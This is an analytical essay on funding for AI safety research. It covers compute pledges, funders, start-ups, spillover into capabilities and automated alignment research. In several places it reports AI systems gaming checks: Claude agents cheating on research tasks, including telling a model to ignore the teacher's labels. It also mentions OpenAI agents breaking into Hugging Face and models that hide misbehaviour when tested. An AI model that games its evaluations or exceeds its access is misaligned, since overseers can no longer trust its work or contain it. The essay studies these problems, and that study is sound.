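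| What counts as the safety field | Yearly spending | Benefit of another $9 million | Chance the campaign needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier example | $100 million | 0.086 | 61% |
| People at safety organisations | $275 million | 0.032 | 23% |
| Those people and one company's compute | $875 million | 0.010 | 7% |

The last row probably understates the donation's value, because grants can pay for research that companies wouldn't do. But it shows how large company budgets have become. Moving one percentage point of that company's research compute to safety would be worth $100 million a year.

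### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received close to that share. Its regular budget was far smaller, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that the team had received about 1–2% of the company's compute.

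Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to their claims. Most said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023, though one said the team had lacked compute from the start. On either account, the team's share of compute depended on having a powerful executive to argue for it.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units a year and the company's total then tripled every year, OpenAI would use 4,000 units over four years. Giving the team 20 units every year would come to 2% of that total, while giving it 20 units spread over all four years would come to 0.5%. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team which of these the promise meant. A useful pledge today would cover a share of current compute and include regular audited figures, such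 as the disclosures Larsen and Dean propose.

A company that wanted to keep such a pledge could take the compute from customers or from capabilities research. Gan (2026) compares the two options in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. In Gan's main example, doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Among the rules tested, the best one that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on the model's assumption about how productive safety research is. If that assumption is about right, a company could get most of the benefit without slowing its capabilities research, but it would lose sales to any rival that didn't do the same.

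### Four sources of money

| Who pays | Usually supports | Usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | Alignment training, tests before release, monitoring | Harm from products already in use, ideas outside company plans |
| Foundations | Independent research, training programmes, policy work | Experiments that need a frontier company's compute |
| Governments | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Most long-term research |
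| Investors | Security and monitoring products | Research without a customer |

Frontier companies have good commercial reasons to pay for safety research that makes a model more reliable. They have less reason to fund a study showing that a chatbot is addictive, since it would mostly help people suing the company. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, and had largely left the study of bias to academics. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses.

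Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, but the universities' share on the same topics was only 6%, so incentives can't be the whole explanation. Outside researchers also lack data on how people use the products, because the companies don't share it. People who mainly fear losing control of AI may not mind a concentration on alignment. The more important question for them is whether company research would still be useful if today's training methods stopped working.

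Companies also fund a little safety research outside their own labs. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute, bringing the fund's total to more than £27 million. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million and cover fields including cryptography and game theory. OpenAI said outside teams could explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". The whole fund is tiny compared with the compute that even 6% of a frontier research budget would buy.

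Coefficient Giving dominates foundation funding for AI safety research. Authors thanked it, under its old name of Open Philanthropy, in 120 of the conference papers, and the next most-thanked philanthropic funder in ten. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts the couple's giving at more than $600 million in fiscal 2025 across all causes, and the largest share of their giving so far has gone to global health. The argument that a good project needs only one willing funder assumed ten funders who decide independently. If one foundation makes most of the decisions, its blind spots matter much more.

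The foundation steers research topics directly. In its call for technical proposals, Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 research areas, starred its favourites and warned applicants that it would hold some others to a high bar. One starred topic was jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, which companies also have reasons to study, so grants don't always direct research away from commercial interests. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* tries to do so more deliberately by asking founders to take on problems "that no one owns".

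Much of this money depends on the success of AI companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and by November 2025 the couple's stake was worth an estimated $500 million. They have moved it into a non-profit vehicle, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Anthropic has since listed its shares. Only part of the money would go to AI safety. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes AI billionaires who also fund medical research and experiments in giving cash to the poor.

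A slowdown that sharply reduced the value of AI companies would therefore reduce donations, perhaps just as safety researchers gained more time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how exposed the field is to an 80% fall in those companies' value within two years. One commenter thought the chance of such a fall was higher than 10%. Another suggested the fall might not matter, because safety funding would be worth much less then. That may be true if AI has stalled for technical reasons, but governments will need to replace the lost donations if they have deliberately slowed AI to give researchers time.

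Governments spend most of their AI safety money on testing. Their teams are small, and Founders Pledge notes that the American and British institutes test models only with the companies' agreement. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill published in June 2026, would give the US testing centre $100 million a year, about ten times its current budget. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* predicted opposition from both parties.

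### What a safety start-up can sell

Investors will fund safety research if someone will buy the result. Companies that use AI want protection from hackers, data leaks and agents that exceed their instructions, and there is clearly a market for it. Cisco bought the AI security start-up Robust Intelligence in 2024, and the security company Check Point agreed to buy another such start-up, Lakera, in 2025. Frontier developers also buy tests of their models, and a law can increase that demand. The draft American bill would require them to hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Because the developers would be paying their own auditors, the licensing body would have to watch for auditors who were too lenient.

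A testing start-up that sells only to frontier AI companies may not satisfy investors. Suppose five frontier companies each spend $4 million a year on outside tests, for a total market of $20 million. An investor who buys in at a $100 million valuation and hopes for a tenfold return needs the start-up to be worth $1 billion. If buyers value such start-ups at ten times their annual revenue, it needs $100 million in annual sales, five times the whole market.

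The start-up could grow by selling to thousands of ordinary businesses, but most of them want help with everyday security and reliability. Or it could sell developers a tool that shows why a model fails, which they will pay more for than a test because it also helps them improve the model. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million in 2025 with Anthropic among its investors. Understanding how a model works internally may help to catch deception and may also help to raise the model's scores. A founder who cares only about catching deception will still have investors and customers asking about scores. The extreme case is Anthropic, which began as a safety company and now sells frontier models.

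Some founders avoid this pressure by taking donations. Two former Google researchers are setting up a non-profit, Sampura Research, to build a "judge" that combines people and AI and helps companies stop their models from exploiting weaknesses. They have raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*. Companies might well pay for such a product, but donors won't require the non-profit to grow.

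Research on AI that doesn't exist yet has almost no buyers. Nobody can sell a theory of how a superintelligent system would reason, and only 27 of the 2,328 safety papers at the conferences dealt with the foundations of agency. Sometimes a use for such research appears later. Redwood Research specialises in AI control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Few companies had an obvious need for that until OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. As Stan points out, Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

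### Why did safety papers multiply?

Funders' choices directly explain only part of the growth. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available did, or 16%. The list of organisations included the frontier companies, and the search probably missed about a tenth of the links. Most of the new papers therefore came from people without visible support from the foundations or the frontier companies. Early grants may still have mattered a great deal, because they paid for the work that made the subject respectable. The search would not detect that influence if, for example, a student chose safety after reading a funded paper.

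Some of the increase probably also comes from researchers relabelling their work, as Buterin suspected developers who read his essays of doing. Ordinary machine-learning work could most easily pass as safety research in interpretability, alignment training and adversarial robustness (making models resist deliberately misleading inputs), which make up 61% of the safety papers since 2019. If all of those papers were relabelled, and the proportion was the same in 2026, the remaining safety papers would still be about 3.3% of the total, more than ten times the whole safety share in 2019.

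A compute cap would give companies a much stronger reason to relabel their work as safety research than researchers have today. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would therefore rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let capabilities research pass as safety.

The remaining explanation is researchers' own interest, which probably accounts for most of the increase. The employees' letter and the recent resignations show that many people inside the companies are worried, but they are weaker evidence about the academics who wrote most of the papers. The timing is better evidence, because the safety share grew especially fast between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT and the first open letter. But by then any student could make a capable model misbehave for a few dollars and write a paper about it,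 so the share might have risen even if nobody had become more afraid of AI.

If so, a funder who pays for one more paper on a popular subject may be paying for work that would have appeared anyway. The conferences accepted 657 papers on interpretability but only nine on control and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them. Some work on control and model organisms appears elsewhere, but a grant is more likely to change what gets done on those two subjects than on interpretability.

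## Does safety research also speed up dangerous capabilities?

A grant for safety research that nobody else would have done can still cause harm, because a method that makes AI safer may also make it more capable or more profitable. Suppose a project increases the world's safety research by s% and the world's capabilities research by c%. In the logarithmic formula used earlier to compare the two kinds of spending, small increases of equal percentage cancel out, so the project helps only if s is larger than c.

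### Two projects

Suppose the world spends $275 million a year on safety research and $10 billion on capabilities research, and a funder is considering two safety projects that cost $10 million each. Either project would increase that year's safety spending by about 3.6%.

- One team wants to find signs of deception inside models. Its tools would also save developers about $50 million of capabilities research, so c is 0.5%. The net gain is 3.1%, and the project is worth funding.
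- The other team wants to train models to follow instructions better. Developers would otherwise have had to spend $500 million to get the same improvement, so c is 5%. The net loss is 1.4%, and the funder should turn the project down.

A project breaks even here when its spillover is worth about $360 million to developers, or 36 times the grant. The break-even point is this high because the safety field is small, so $10 million makes a big difference to it. Counting a frontier company's own safety spending, which brought the total to $875 million in the earlier example, lowers the break-even point to about $114 million. Spillover therefore becomes a greater concern for funders as the safety field grows.

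A limit on capabilities can turn the second project from a net loss into a net gain. If governments hold AI to a fixed schedule, a better training method doesn't bring dangerous AI closer, and the project is worth the full 3.6%. A limit that covers half of the world's capabilities research would cut c to 2.5% and leave a net gain of about 1%. An ordinary compute cap wouldn't have this effect unless the government kept tightening it, because a better method gets more out of the permitted compute.

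### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known case of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Safety researchers developed the technique for language models, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

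In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He considered training AI on people's judgements of its actions the simplest plausible way to align it. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, partly because people judge consequences badly. But most researchers he spoke to thought the approach was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might fail. He thought a working version would let them study the failures, and that more ambitious methods could build on it.

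Christiano argued that the work had not sped up AI much. Few people worked on safety, and somebody else would have developed the technique anyway. Without it, people would also have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up. His "wild" guess was that his work on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thought it unwise to delay AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want, which he compared to blocking improvements to the tax code so that the public keeps hating taxes.

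A commenter whom Christiano calls Oliver found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. Oliver thought that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought that people were excited because ChatGPT was easy to use, and that training it on good example conversations would have worked about as well. Oliver later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained with the next best alternative to human feedback and behaved so badly that Oliver considered it commercially unviable. Sydney is some evidence that human feedback mattered, but this relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained it.

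Christiano and Oliver were not very far apart by the end of their longer exchange. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, and Oliver estimated eight to 16. Oliver credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which makes its share at least four to eight weeks. If dangerous AI was eight years away at the time, eight weeks was about 2% of the time remaining, so human feedback would have been worthwhile if it made safety research just 2% more productive. That seems likely, given how many safety papers now study alignment training.

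Oliver was less worried about lost time than about ChatGPT having drawn Google and Microsoft into a race and made regulation harder. The comparison of s with c leaves out these effects. The objection Christiano himself found most compelling was that safety researchers could have worked on something else and waited for others to develop human feedback. He had expected the more ambitious methods to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about 100 times larger.

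Another commenter argued that the work was neutral if others would have done it anyway and harmful if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that any harm has to be compared with the benefit. He was right about the second point, since the commenter's argument considers c and ignores s.

### What a safety score measures

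If more capable models do better on a safety test, a company can present ordinary progress as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how common such tests were. They combined chat models' results on a dozen capabilities tests into one score, which captured about 71% of the variation in those results between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse order.

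| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral rules | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 79% |
| Calibration error | Knows how often it is right | 20% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks that get round safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just agree with the user | −67% |
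| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the tests mostly tracked capability. A funder gains little by paying for a better TruthfulQA score, since the next generation of models would probably score higher anyway. Where the figures are negative, problems got worse as models improved, which is a reason to fund other work.

These correlations don't measure c, though, because they compare finished models and can't show how much any one project helped developers. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, builds a formal model in which a share of alignment funding ends up advancing capabilities, and uses this kind of correlation as that share. Above a certain share, raising more money doesn't help. That conclusion is sensible, since expanding a project that does net harm increases the harm. But scores on a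 test can correlate closely with capability across models even if a particular method raises the score without making models more capable.

Later studies mostly support the finding that capability doesn't automatically bring safer behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for capability but 0.09 points lower for avoiding harm.

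The result for sycophancy has held up less well. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that in Google's Gemini 2.5, the larger model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, as Ren and colleagues would have predicted, but in Gemini 3 the larger model was slightly less so. Developers can apparently change such a trend by training models differently.

Correlations can also be misleading when they are based on few models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a strong trade-off between two safety tests for AI agents when they had seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 (+0.02). They also found that one test's correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 or 0.16, depending on how they scored the same answers. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so chance is unlikely to explain correlations of 80%, but it could easily explain one of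 20%.

Safety may not be a single property. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models' results on eight safety tests and found that the tests measured three separate abilities.

### Which kinds of work spill over most?

The table gives a rough judgement for four kinds of safety research.

| Kind of work | How it could help capabilities | Likely spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Models become more useful to customers | High |
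| Evaluations | Developers get a target to train towards | Low for bad behaviour, higher for skills |
| Interpretability | Developers learn why a model fails | Uncertain |
| Control and monitoring | Companies can use models they would otherwise hold back | Low for research, higher for sales |

An evaluation can be used for something other than its original purpose. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was designed for experiments on supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors. Ren and colleagues found that GPQA scores had a 78% correlation with capability, and Wang and colleagues used GPQA to measure knowledge.

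The evidence is weakest for interpretability, which Ren and colleagues left out because it had no well-established tests. A company could measure the spillover directly by giving a new interpretability tool to some of its capabilities teams but not others and comparing their progress.

Safety research can also cause harm without speeding up capabilities. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a technique for precisely controlling a model's behaviour could also help a terrorist who gets hold of the model. It recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of this risk, and suggests that work on AI control may avoid some of it.

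### What 97% against 23% meant

AI models now do some safety research. If they speed it up more than they speed up capabilities research, automation could do more for safety than any plausible grant. The most quoted evidence is Anthropic's comparison on one task, in which its models closed 97% of a gap and two human researchers closed 23%.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the task, which imitates people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A small model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. A score of 0% means the larger model does no better than the small one, and 100% means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

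The comparison somewhat favors Claude, because its copies worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112. Claude could also start from the code for the researchers' methods. The best method it found scored 94% on mathematics and 47% on programming, but another did worse on programming than using no method at all. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

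A later experiment went better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. Claude's methods improved small models on all ten and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that on deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. The researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while Claude made more than 150 attempts.

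Claude Sonnet 5 also worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for Anthropic's usual training. This is much better evidence that automated safety research can be useful in practice.

The experiment provides little evidence about spillover, however. Its rules rejected any method that made a model clearly less capable but accepted methods that made it more capable. Since the experiment already included capabilities tests, reporting the gains as well as the losses would be an easy way to start measuring c.

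### Can AI speed up safety as much as capabilities?

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, think safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), this difference arises because safety researchers have to show what nobody can make a system do, while capabilities researchers have to show what it can do. One success can prove that a model can do something, but to be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 tries, a tester needs about 3,000 tries without misbehaviour. Even that assumes the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

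Both of Anthropic's experiments gave Claude a score to improve, but many safety problems don't have one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that on such problems, AI could produce safety research that looks convincing but is wrong, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training an AI to please human reviewers doesn't remove the mistakes they tend to miss. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. If three checks each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together.

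Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic, is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*. He thinks people only need to build an AI that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to continue it. They could still read and understand its work, and researchers have already found ways to score work in several parts of the field. But he admits that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear answers. In an informal poll there around November 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, which suggests the tools had a modest effect, adding about 11–33% to each person's output.

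Cheating makes the agents' work harder to check. In the later experiment, Anthropic's monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of that work. In the earlier one, Claude noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the larger model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. People caught this because the task was simple enough to inspect.

Capabilities research has vague problems too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found early evidence in July that agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research on their own. The gap between how much AI speeds up safety research and how much it speeds up capabilities research may therefore be smaller than a comparison of the easiest tasks suggests. Chan and colleagues want companies to measure this gap, for example by asking staff on safety teams and other teams how much AI speeds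 up their work.

A company can offset some of the gap by giving safety more compute. If AI made capabilities research three times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, safety would fall behind by a factor of 1.5. Gan models a company that puts 5% of its compute into safety. The company could restore the balance by raising that share to 7.5%, or to about 11% if research speed grows only with the square root of compute. But more compute won't help if people can't check the results any faster.

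Faster progress also leaves less time for each model to help with safety before a better one replaces it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that doubling the pace halves this time. A waiting period that exempts safety research, as Anthropic's does, gives safety teams first use of each new model. Claude took five days to reach 97% on the supervision task and 60 hours to improve the early Opus 4.8, so even Anthropic's 14-day wait is long enough for several such projects.
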